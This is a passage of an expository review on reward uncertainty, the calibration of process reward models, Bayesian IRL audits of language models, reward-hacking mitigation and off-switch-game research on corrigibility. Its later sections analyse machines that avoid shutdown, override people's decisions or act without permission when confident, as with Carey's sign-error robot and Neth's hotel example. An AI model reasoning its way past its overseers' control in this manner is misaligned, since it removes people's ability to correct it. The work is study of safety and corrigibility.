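One cause is that the process reward model's score does not depend on which language model will continue the solution. The weakest of the six language models solved 23% of the MATH500 problems in a single attempt and the strongest solved 80%, so no single probability could be accurate for both. Using the same score for all of them amounts to assuming a fixed level of skill, which is similar to an observer assuming the wrong β.

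Park and colleagues corrected the scores by retraining the last layer to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate, using partial solutions to 500 training problems. The ECE fell for every language model on both problem sets, to between 0.004 and 0.10 on AIME.

The best of these figures is less impressive than it looks because the weakest model solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems in one attempt, so predicting zero every time would also give an ECE of about 0.004. When Park and colleagues gave every bin equal weight, the errors on AIME remained between 0.13 and 0.40, and on MATH500 they rose slightly for two of the six models.

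Overestimates can lower accuracy when a system uses the scores to decide how many solutions to try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success requires log(0.01) / log(1 − p) attempts, which is 1 at p = 0.99 and 21 at p = 0.2. With the original scores, the system made about one of a possible 64 attempts per MATH500 problem, and the weakest model's accuracy was 23%, compared with 48% with all 64 attempts. With corrected scores, that model used 64% of the attempts and reached 46%.

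### Auditing a language model with Bayesian IRL

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply Bayesian IRL to a language model as the demonstrator to infer the objective it learned in training. In their main experiment they already know that objective, because they trained the model themselves to avoid responses that a toxicity classifier rates as toxic.

The audit has three stages. First, the auditor pairs responses from the model before and after training, treats the trained model's response as the preferred one, and infers a posterior over rewards. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features taken from the language model, and each weight has a normal prior. Next, the auditor updates the posterior over five rounds of data and examines where the posterior is uncertain. Finally, the auditor trains the original model on the posterior's mean reward and checks whether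 it improves as much as it would with the true reward.

The Bradley–Terry model is better justified here than it is for human labellers. If training reached the exact optimum of its objective, the reward minus κ times the KL divergence from the original model, the trained model would multiply the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(reward / κ). Given one response from each model, the chance that a particular one came from the trained model would then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards divided by κ. Real training stops short of the optimum, and assuming the wrong κ would rescale the inferred reward.

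Bou and colleagues treat a posterior that narrows from round to round as evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous, and a posterior that widens as a warning of conflicting data or a wrong model. But their approximation has to narrow whatever the data contain. It gives every weight its own normal distribution, and the best-fitting standard deviation σ after each round satisfies

1/σ_new² = 1/σ_old² + α² Σ x² E[ p(1 − p) ]

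The sum is over pairs of responses, where x is the difference between the two responses on the relevant feature and p is the predicted preference probability, averaged over the new distribution. The constant α sets the scale of the likelihood. No term in the sum can be negative, so σ can't grow unless the computation has not converged.

Contradictory data also narrow the posterior. Suppose 500 choices come from someone who prefers A to B by 3 and another 500 from someone who prefers B to A by 3, and the learner pools them with β = 1 and a standard normal prior. The 90% interval for A's advantage runs from about −0.10 to 0.10. The posterior puts most of its probability on A and B being almost equally good, which is wrong for both people.

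The approximation can also give too small a standard deviation in a direction that the data do not identify. Suppose two features always take the same value, so that the data constrain only the sum of their weights. Each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and the data add 99 units of precision. The approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, which implies 0.14 for the difference between them. The correct standard deviation for the difference is still its prior value, 1.41. Features taken from a language model are often strongly correlated, so a milder form of this error is likely in practice.

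Bou and colleagues measure the narrowing by the log determinant of the covariance matrix, which fell from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five. This measure adds up contributions from every weight, so small changes in each weight can produce the reduction they call dramatic. The language model represents text with 2,048 numbers. If the reward has one weight for each, the average standard deviation fell by only about 16%. They also take a value of −1,285 for a larger model as a sign of a better-identified reward. That model uses 4,096 numbers, so on the same assumption its average standard deviation would be about 6% larger than the smaller model's after five rounds.

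Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five rounds, so any extra narrowing must come from more data or from the approximation. Accuracy at recognising the trained model's response was 76% with one round and 75% with five.

Only comparisons with the toxicity classifier can provide evidence that the reward is correct. The inferred reward was higher for the non-toxic response in a toxic/non-toxic pair 80% of the time after one round and 83% after five. When Bou and colleagues trained the model on the first-round reward, it learned to produce useless fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words. Training on rewards from later rounds gave fluent responses and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. This is good evidence for the later rewards, but training used only the posterior's mean, so it does not test the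 posterior's width.

Bou and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.053 for pairs. This score is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. A model that picks the wrong response in 25% of pairs must score at least 0.062, because the squared gap for each mistake is at least 0.25. The reported score and a 25% error rate therefore can't both describe the same probabilities and labels. Rescaling the probabilities before scoring them might explain the discrepancy.

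The uncertainty diagnostics work better for detecting unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected responses. The variance of the inferred reward ranked an affected response above a normal one 86% to 88% of the time, compared with at most 71% for the mean reward and 58% for the toxicity classifier's own output.

The reported correlation between the variance and a response's distance from the training data is 0.989. In a model that multiplies fixed features by uncertain weights, variance grows with the squares of the features, much as distance does, so a high correlation is expected even if the inferred reward is wrong. A misleading feature that was common in the training data would not produce high variance. If the trained model's responses had often contained one of the keywords, the posterior could have given that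 keyword a high reward with little uncertainty.

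## Using reward uncertainty to abstain, ask or act cautiously

A machine with a reward posterior can do nothing, ask a question, or pick an action that works tolerably well under most of the rewards its posterior allows, instead of choosing the action with the highest average reward. These options protect people only if the posterior is wide in the cases where the machine is wrong about the reward.

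### When to stop or ask

A machine with data D should act at once only if the best action's expected reward is at least as high as the value of stopping and the value of asking:

max E[ R(a) | D ] ≥ v_stop and max E[ R(a) | D ] ≥ v_ask

v_ask = E{ max E[ R(a) | D, answer ] } − c

Each maximum is over actions a, v_stop is the value of doing nothing, and c is the penalty for asking. The outer average in v_ask is over the answers the machine expects. Asking helps only if some answer would change the machine's choice. If the train and the bus are the only options, for example, the machine has no reason to ask about something that raises or lowers both rewards equally.

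*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies the stopping part of this rule to language models. The model stops partway through a solution once the expected reward from continuing falls below a fixed reward for abstaining. If its chance of success is overestimated, as it was by the process reward models that Park and colleagues tested, the model would keep working on problems it should abandon.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses the value of information to decide when an assistant should ask about an ambiguous request. A language model lists possible intentions, scores how well each fits the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. The assistant then compares the value of asking with the value of acting, including the chance that the user will correct a mistake afterwards. In a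 household planning task, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for an assistant fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct it, it often calculated that asking first would gain nothing.

The assistant's model of the user differed from the simulated users in the test, so these results are some evidence that the rule tolerates errors in the user model. But both were language models prompted with an intention, so they may be much more similar to each other than to a person.

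### How overconfidence removes the reason to ask

Suppose packet A is better than packet B by 1 for every shopper. A shopping robot starts with even odds on whether A or B is better by 1, assumes β = 1, and watches 20 purchases. Some shoppers overlook A on some trips, as the peanut buyer did, and then they buy B. If the robot asks, the shopper looks at both packets and answers correctly, and the robot follows the answer.

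| Trips on which the shopper overlooks A | Typical purchases of A and B | Robot's probability that A is better | Gain from asking, as the robot calculates it | Real gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 and 5 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0 |
| One in three | 10 and 10 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half | 7 and 13 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 1 |
| All | 0 and 20 | 0.0000002% | 0.000000002 | 1 |

If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1, the robot asks only the shopper who overlooks A on a third of trips. The shopper who never sees A would gain as much from a question as anyone, but the robot places the lowest value on asking this shopper, because a consistent mistake produces consistent data, which the robot treats as strong evidence.

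Even an unprompted answer might not help. After 20 purchases of B, the odds in favour of B are about 485 million to 1. If the robot believes that shoppers answer correctly 99.9% of the time, hearing "A" lowers the odds only to about 486,000 to 1, so it still buys B.

In the commuter example, the estimated value of asking falls as data accumulate. The observer assumes β = 2 when the commuter's β is 1, so it picks the bicycle over the train and loses 0.25. With a flat prior, it typically values a question about the two options at 0.08 after ten mornings and less than 0.001 after a hundred. If it asks only when this value exceeds 0.02, it would ask early on and then stop, although the real gain from asking is 0.25 throughout.

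### Deciding that demonstrations are sufficient

A robot that learns from demonstrations needs a rule for when to stop requesting them. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure regret as a share of what a robot could gain over random behaviour:

normalised regret = (best return − robot's return) / (best return − random policy's return)

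The robot samples rewards from its posterior and calculates, for each one, the share of the possible improvement that its current policy misses. It then uses Brown and Niekum's value-at-risk method to put a high-confidence bound on the 95th percentile of these shares. It declares the demonstrations sufficient once the bound is at or below a threshold ε that the user chooses. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the robot must be 95% sure that its policy achieves at least 70% of the possible improvement.

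They compared this rule with two simpler ones in a gridworld, a driving task, Lunar Lander and a task with a pit of lava. One stops when the learned policy has not changed for several demonstrations in a row. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy reproduces all of them. The score was F1, which is 1 when the robot never stops too early and never continues once its regret is low enough.

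In the gridworld and driving tasks, the regret rule scored close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, while the unchanged-policy rule scored much lower. The held-out rule's scores were not significantly different from the regret rule's, but it needed more demonstrations than the regret rule in all the tasks. The unchanged-policy rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the regret rule in the gridworld and driving tasks and many more in the other two. Letting the robot choose where the next demonstration started cut the number of demonstrations it needed by a further 13%.

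F1 gives the same weight to stopping too early as to asking for one demonstration too many, although the first is usually worse. A robot that stopped too early in 6 of 100 runs and was right in the rest would still score 0.97, despite missing its 5% target.

The simulated demonstrations in these tests were optimal. When Trinh and colleagues made some of them suboptimal, accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were suboptimal, but the rate of false positives, in which the robot stopped too early, passed 5% when about 20% were. The number of demonstrations the robot requested showed no clear trend as the suboptimal share rose. Because β was fixed, the robot did not treat noisy demonstrations as weaker evidence, which would have led it to request more. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating β first in a calibration phase.

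They then asked 11 people to teach both the gridworld and the driving task under each rule, with a regret threshold of 0.3. In the gridworld, participants received a reward function to teach, and in the driving task they wrote their own. Participants did not know which rule was operating.

| | Regret bound | Unchanged policy | Held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
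| Gridworld: rating of the learned policy (1 to 5) | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating of the learned policy (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. On average, 14% of the gridworld demonstrations and 8% of the driving demonstrations were suboptimal, even though the drivers were following rewards they had written themselves. Both figures are below the level at which early stopping became common in the simulations. The robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in simulation, perhaps because people chose informative ones.

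This result is encouraging for cases where people make occasional errors on a simple task. It is weaker evidence about whether the 95% bound holds, because the study mainly measured how well participants thought the policy matched their intentions. The researchers knew every participant's reward function, so a similar study could count how often the true regret exceeded the bound, though it would need many more than 11 people.

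### Caution about what the designer left out

People can also give a robot a reward function directly, and it may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp( β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training )

In one example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her training map contains no lava, so the reward weight on lava has no effect on behaviour there. That weight is therefore unidentifiable, and it remains as uncertain in the posterior as it was in the prior.

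The robot must then take this uncertainty into account when it plans. Suppose that, under the prior, crossing a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10 or 10, and a shortcut over one such square saves 1. The shortcut is worth 1 on average, so a robot that maximises average reward takes it. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because the shortcut could be worth −9.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled rewards from the posterior and had a robot plan for the worst of them. On test maps with 5% lava, this cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed Alice's reward literally, even when the cautious robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It did less well when Alice's reward relied on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets. The training behaviour then depended on the classifier's labels, so it was harder to find a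 reward on the raw readings that matched this behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward was.

One planning detail that mattered was whether to find the worst reward for the whole route or separately for each square. Suppose a route crosses three unfamiliar terrains, each of which is terrible in an independent 10% of the posterior. With 100 samples, there is less than a 10% chance that at least one of them makes all three terrains terrible at once, but almost every set of 100 includes a terrible value for each terrain. Taking the worst value for each square was much more reliable in the tests, although it assumes a combination of values that might be very unlikely.

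The other detail was the zero point, the behaviour whose reward is set to zero under every candidate. If a designer chooses staying still, it looks perfectly safe, and the robot moves only when moving is better under all the candidates. Choosing a different behaviour would make that one look safe instead. The average behaviour from training worked best as the zero point in the tests, where the training and test maps were similar.

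This kind of caution is less sensitive to an error in the designer model than the decision to ask is, because the training map contains no evidence about lava that the robot could overinterpret. But it relies heavily on the prior. A prior that tied the weight on lava closely to the weight on dirt would make the robot confident that lava is safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the prior must include a reasonable approximation to the true reward, and that a robot planning this way avoids an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares taking the worst of 100 sampled rewards with subtracting a penalty for variance, which also penalises good surprises.

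### Trading the average against the worst cases

Planning only for the worst case can make a machine useless, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy road. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user choose a compromise. Their method selects the policy that maximises

λ × average return + (1 − λ) × average return over the worst 5% of the posterior

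At λ = 1 the worst cases get no extra weight, and at λ = 0 only the worst cases count. The 5% is adjustable. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace a machine's parts. Doing nothing was cheaper on average but could be very expensive as the machine aged. The policy for λ = 1 never replaced anything, while the policy for λ = 0 always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes earlier. Intermediate values of λ gave slightly lower average returns but much better results in the worst cases.

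In another example, a demonstration crossed white squares and never touched red ones. The policy that was optimal for the average reward took a shortcut through red. The most cautious policy avoided red when the method measured return relative to the demonstrator's, but crossed one red square when it measured return alone, because white squares might carry a penalty too. As in inverse reward design, which action looks safe depends on the baseline.

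Brown and colleagues evaluated these policies on the same posterior they had used to choose them, so the experiments do not test whether the posterior's worst 5% is right. They say that the method does not guarantee safety. If the posterior is overconfident, the machine can take a risk even at the most cautious setting. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 with 96% probability and loses 9 with 4% probability, while a detour gives 0. The shortcut averages 0.6 over the whole posterior and −7 over the worst 5%, so the machine takes it only if λ is above 0.92. If the learner started at even odds and counted every observation twice, the chance of the loss would fall from 4% to 0.17%. The average over the worst 5% would then be 0.65, and the machine would take the shortcut at every λ, including 0.

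### Decisions without prior weights

A machine can avoid relying on prior probabilities by considering every reward that fits the data equally. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the output x that minimises the largest possible loss:

x* = argmin over x of max over r of loss(r, x)

where r ranges over the feasible set. The resulting worst-case loss also gives a rule for abstention, since a machine can ask for more data whenever it is too high.

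In their example, Alice values three kinds of object on a road. The learner estimates how much she prefers one driving policy to another from one demonstration and five comparisons. The rewards consistent with this data give values from −0.62 to 1.02. The learner reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, and the true value is 0.39. Choosing an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have given an error of 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the learner can also detect that the data do not yet determine which policy Alice prefers.

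A drawback of the rule is that it ignores probabilities. In the shortcut example, it would limit the expected loss to 0.9 under either reward by taking the shortcut on 10% of trips, whether the danger had a probability of 4%, 50% or one in a million.

The guarantee also depends on the demonstrator model, because the model determines which rewards fit the data. Lazzati and Metelli treat each comparison in the example as a strict constraint, so one wrong answer can exclude the true reward. If Alice answers incorrectly 5% of the time, there is a 23% chance that at least one of her five answers is wrong. Consistent mistakes are worse. If the shopper never notices A but the shopping robot assumes optimal choice, the robot keeps only rewards under which B is at least as good as A. It then calculates a worst-case loss of zero for buying B, when the real loss is 1.

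### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes reducing an action's value when estimates of it disagree. With the settings in the main experiments, the score is

score = μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

where μ is the average value from an ensemble, σ_m is the standard deviation among its members, and σ_h is the standard deviation among human ratings. The method assumes that

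average size of the reward error ≤ f(σ_m, σ_h)

for some function f that increases with both kinds of disagreement. A large enough f satisfies this for any bounded error, but such an f gives no reason to trust actions with low disagreement. The assumption is useful only if errors are small wherever disagreement is small.

Singha tested the method in grids with a goal worth 10 and traps that gave a reward of 4 but were bad under the true objective. In the 10 × 10 grid, it visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for a standard method. However, its average reward was 1.23, while going directly to the goal would give about 8, so it seems to have avoided the traps without learning to reach the goal reliably.

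A smaller test separated the two sources of disagreement. Trap visits fell from 16.2 to 4 with ensemble disagreement alone, to 9 with human disagreement alone, and to about zero with both. The ensemble result is the best support for the assumption, since nothing in the design forced the members to disagree about traps. The human result is much weaker evidence. It came from three simulated raters, and Singha gave one of them a noise level of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else. That setting made typical disagreement almost three times as high at traps.

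The assumption fails when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose hurried raters all like summaries that copy the opening sentences. The ensemble gives copying an average value of 4, with σ_m = σ_h = 0.1, although its true value is 1. It correctly values an original summary at 3, but σ_m and σ_h are both 0.4 because raters find it harder to judge. After discounting, copying scores 3.3 and the original scores 1.7, so the worse summary goes from scoring a third higher to scoring twice as high. Singha acknowledges that ensembles can agree spuriously and adds human disagreement as a safeguard, but here the raters also agree that copying is good.

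Such cases are realistic because language reward models share errors, and disagreement between them is only weakly related to error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also stresses both points.

The formula has problems even when disagreement does track error. It divides negative values too, so an action with an average of −10 and a total disagreement of 4 scores −2 and ranks above a guaranteed loss of 3. It also depends on the units of reward. An action with an average of 4 and a disagreement of 1 scores lower than one with an average of 3 and a disagreement of 0.4, but dividing all the rewards by ten reverses the order. Subtracting a multiple of the disagreement from the average would avoid both problems, but not the problem of shared mistakes.

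A fairer test of the assumption would add the extra rater noise to randomly chosen squares and include some traps that all the raters like.

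## Using reward uncertainty to justify deference to people

A machine that maximises a fixed reward usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it gets no more reward once it is off. Some AI safety researchers hope that reward uncertainty can remove this reason. A machine that is unsure what people want can treat an attempt to stop it as evidence that its plan is bad. Deference is more demanding than asking a question, because the machine must accept the person's decision even if its own posterior still favours the plan.

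### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. A machine is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

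A rational person allows the action only if U is at least zero. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0, which is never less than acting or switching off would yield. Averaging over the machine's beliefs gives

E[ max(U, 0) ] ≥ max( E[U], 0 )

Deferring is therefore never worse in expectation, and it is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. The argument works only because the person's decision depends on U. A machine gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning, because lightning is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one.

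*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, who co-invented the game. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's distribution for the hotel's value to her is uniform from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

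Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 0.6 × 30 + 0.1 × 0.4 × (−20) = 15.4

which still beats booking at once. Now suppose that Rob has a wrong posterior, uniform from 5 to 15. Booking still seems to be worth 10, but Rob sees no chance that Alice dislikes the hotel, so her answer can only do harm by blocking a good booking 10% of the time. Deferring seems to be worth 9. Rob books without asking, even if the hotel's true value to Alice is −20. Asking her would have prevented that loss nine times out of ten.

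The two posteriors have the same mean and differ only in width. More generally, let G be the average of max(U, 0) and L the average of max(−U, 0). If the machine expects the action to be good overall, and the person errs equally often whatever U is, deferring is better when

error rate < L / (G + L)

In the hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8, so Rob defers as long as Alice errs less than 31% of the time. When the posterior runs from 5 to 15, L is zero and Rob tolerates no errors. The next table applies the rule to normal posteriors with a mean of 10.

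| Standard deviation of the posterior | Highest error rate at which the machine still defers |
|---|---|
| 40 | 35% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 2.5 | 0.0002% |

The tolerated error rate falls much faster than the posterior's standard deviation. The earlier learner that counted each of a driver's decisions 20 times had a standard deviation about 4.5 times too small. If the correct standard deviation here were 20, the same mistake would cut the tolerated error rate from 22% to 0.2%.

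### What kind of mistakes the person makes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the person's mistakes with the Boltzmann model. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. For any pattern of mistakes, the advantage of deferring over the machine's best alternative is

gain = Cov( U, π(U) ) − |E[U]| × P(the person overrules the machine's best guess)

The covariance measures how closely the person's decision tracks the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for normal posteriors, the covariance equals the posterior variance times the average slope of π. As the posterior narrows, the covariance shrinks towards zero but the second term remains. A machine that is certain of U therefore has no reason to defer to anyone who sometimes errs. This is sometimes the right result. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool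 should not offer the toddler an off switch.

A designer could try to encourage deference by making the machine less certain than the evidence warrants. In a simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the machine a noisy signal of what each customer wanted and varied the width of its beliefs. Wider beliefs increased the machine's incentive to wait. But the machine was most useful when the width matched the true Bayesian posterior, and the loss from excess uncertainty grew when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately (that is, calibrate it), because an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

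Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that normal beliefs and Boltzmann mistakes are often unrealistic. Their version needs only five numbers. These are the probability p⁺ that the action is good, its average values e⁺ when good and e⁻ when bad, and the probabilities r⁺ and r⁻ that the person decides correctly in each case. With p⁻ = 1 − p⁺, deferring is worth

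p⁺ r⁺ e⁺ + p⁻ (1 − r⁻) e⁻

This is the version in their proof. The theorem as printed has r⁻ in place of 1 − r⁻.

In the formula, the value of deferring depends on which kind of mistake Alice makes. If she approves every hotel she would like and half of those she would dislike, deferring is worth 14, so Rob asks. If she rejects every hotel she would dislike and half of those she would like, deferring is worth 9, so Rob books without asking. The machine therefore has more reason to bypass an overcautious supervisor than a careless one.

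Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any pattern of human error, but their formula multiplies averages of quantities that may not be independent. Suppose a good hotel is equally likely to be worth 2 or 58, and Alice wrongly rejects half of those worth 2 but none worth 58. Her mistakes lose 0.5 per good hotel on average, while the formula gives 7.5. The formula's five numbers are enough only if the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is.

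### Robots that learn from orders

The off-switch game takes the machine's uncertainty as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that has to learn about the reward from the orders themselves. In each round, a person orders one of several actions. The robot updates its estimate of the person's reward weights, then takes the action that looks best under that estimate, whether or not it was the one ordered. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage is the extra reward the robot earns compared with following every order.

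There is a tradeoff between how often a robot obeys a person and how much it can improve on that person's decisions. A robot that follows every order can do no better than the person giving the orders. If its model is right, a robot that acts on its posterior mean estimate of the reward does at least as well on average in every round. It follows fewer orders as it learns and eventually obeys only the optimal ones, so it ends up following every order only if the person is perfectly rational. When the person is less reliable, the robot's eventual advantage over full obedience is larger but takes longer to appear, because each order is weaker evidence about the reward.

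Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong model. A wrong β can change what a robot does if it acts on the posterior mean. Suppose the robot starts 90% sure that A is better than B by 1 and 10% sure that B is better than A by 1, and the person orders B twice. If the robot assumes β = 1, the odds in favour of A fall from 9 to 1.2, so it does A. If it assumes β = 2, the odds fall to 0.16, so it does B.

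A robot that acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate does B in both cases, because a wrong β only rescales its estimated weights. If the limit on the size of the weights is generous, this robot also follows the person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. The posterior-mean robot is not guaranteed to do this.

This robustness wouldn't have helped the commuter's observer, because the bicycle's reward was fixed in advance. The maximum-likelihood robot also ignores the prior and keeps no measure of uncertainty, so it can't use uncertainty as a reason to defer.

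Missing features do more damage than extra ones. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, a maximum-likelihood robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct list, and it eventually reached the full autonomy advantage. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than one that followed every order. The cup example suggests why. If a person orders a high route to keep the coffee away from their chest, a robot that knows only about height will treat the order as a mistake and choose the low route.

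Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few, although a longer list makes it more likely that a wrong feature fits by chance. They also propose a burn-in test in which the robot obeys its first several orders (ten in their simulations) and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. If the share it would have obeyed is not close to 100%, the robot concludes that its features are wrong and stays obedient permanently. With features missing, this robot did better than one without the test, and with the right features it did just as well.

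A robot that knows only one feature can only prefer the option with the most or the least of it. If there are ten options and the person's orders depend on something else, the robot would have followed only about 20% of them, so it would fail the test. Like a low estimated β, a failed test is a useful warning, but a pass doesn't show that the model is right. With ten options and nine known features, each option is generally the best under some set of weights, so every order passes even though a tenth feature is missing.

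### A robot with a sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that an off switch should work even when the robot's model contains a mistake, since that is when people most need it. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

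The faulty robot is still uncertain, and its probabilities for the two cases are correct. But it rates the risky action above the safe one in both cases, so no order can change its choice, including an order to shut down. This leads to a loss of 50 with 5% probability, which lowers the expected total by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the robot isn't worth using, however the person gives orders.

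Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown instructions solves this version of the problem. The person orders the safe action and then a shutdown, which stops a faulty robot before it does harm. This yields 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. This solution fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works, because a faulty robot expects to gain by avoiding it.

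Carey considers giving the robot extra reward for accepting shutdown. A large reward leads even a working robot to shut down and achieve nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would have earned by carrying on, the outcome depends on trivial details. The robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids shutdown if the switch contains parts it could put to some slight use.

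The burn-in test would not reliably catch this kind of error. Carey describes a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad action as the same. The person chooses the good one every time, and the robot predicts each choice correctly. After the burn-in period, the robot performs the bad one. Carey therefore favours a small override module that engineers can verify separately and that keeps working when the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong.

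### Private information

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) shows that without this assumption, a machine can have good reason not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person who wants the same outcome.

In one example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant can see which version the code suits. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

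| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by approving only on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older kind of code without asking and asks only about the newer kind, which the person again approves only on version 2.0.

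Giving the person more information can reduce deference further. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks if the person sees only the first digit. If the person sees the full version number, the best assistant asks about one kind of code and runs the other immediately. When the assistant asks only if the one very harmful combination of code and version is possible, the person can use the full version number to identify that combination. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

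Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the machine has no useful information that the person lacks, or if it can tell the person everything it has seen. Limited communication is less reliable and can make the machine defer less. When the machine does act without permission in these cases, it raises the average payoff, so this is a problem only if the payoff function leaves out something the person cares about. The machine's reward posterior would then be wrong too.

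### Misleading answers

Neth questions three premises of the deference result: that the machine maximises expected utility, that it is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and that it has perfect access to the person's preferences.

Designers might deliberately reject the first premise so that a machine gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose Rob judges each option by the worst 5% of its outcomes, and Alice errs 10% of the time. If Rob defers, there is a 4% chance of booking a hotel that Alice dislikes, with an average loss of 20. The worst 5% of outcomes average −16. Rob therefore does nothing, which is worth 0, even though deferring is worth 15.4 on average.

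The second premise is doubtful because real machines usually have to approximate Bayesian updating, and a sophisticated one would assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Neth points out that, however small that probability is, in some situations the machine maximises expected utility by refusing free information.

Neth's case against the third premise is the most relevant to calibration. Suppose Rob's distribution over the hotel's value to Alice runs from −10 to 90, so that he is 90% sure she will like it. Booking has an expected value of 40, and deferring to an Alice who is always right has an expected value of 40.5. Deferring gains so little that Rob stops doing it once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. Alice might give such an answer because she misheard the question or deceived herself about what she wants. If Rob's prior were more confident, an even smaller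 chance of error would be enough to stop him from deferring.

Asking could do no harm if Rob could hear the answer and still choose freely. But at a 2% error rate, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said. A rejection would be correct 84% of the time, but the average loss from a hotel she dislikes is only 5, while the average gain from one she likes is 45. So even if Rob's posterior is perfectly calibrated, most of the rejections Rob overrides are correct.

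Neth accepts that Rob is right to override Alice if his prior is reasonable, since this gives her the better result on average. But the off-switch game appealed to researchers because it seemed to remove the need to specify people's preferences correctly in advance. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to specify the prior correctly instead, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier.

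### Fully updated deference

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the original game from a single decision to 100 rounds and gives the machine two possible actions. If the person responds to the first proposal with an order to shut down, the machine learns that the first action is bad. The second might still be good, and 99 rounds remain, so the machine does better by staying on and proposing it. Adding "wait" as a third possible reply solves this, because the person can then reject one action without ending the game, and an order to shut down shows that no available action is worthwhile.

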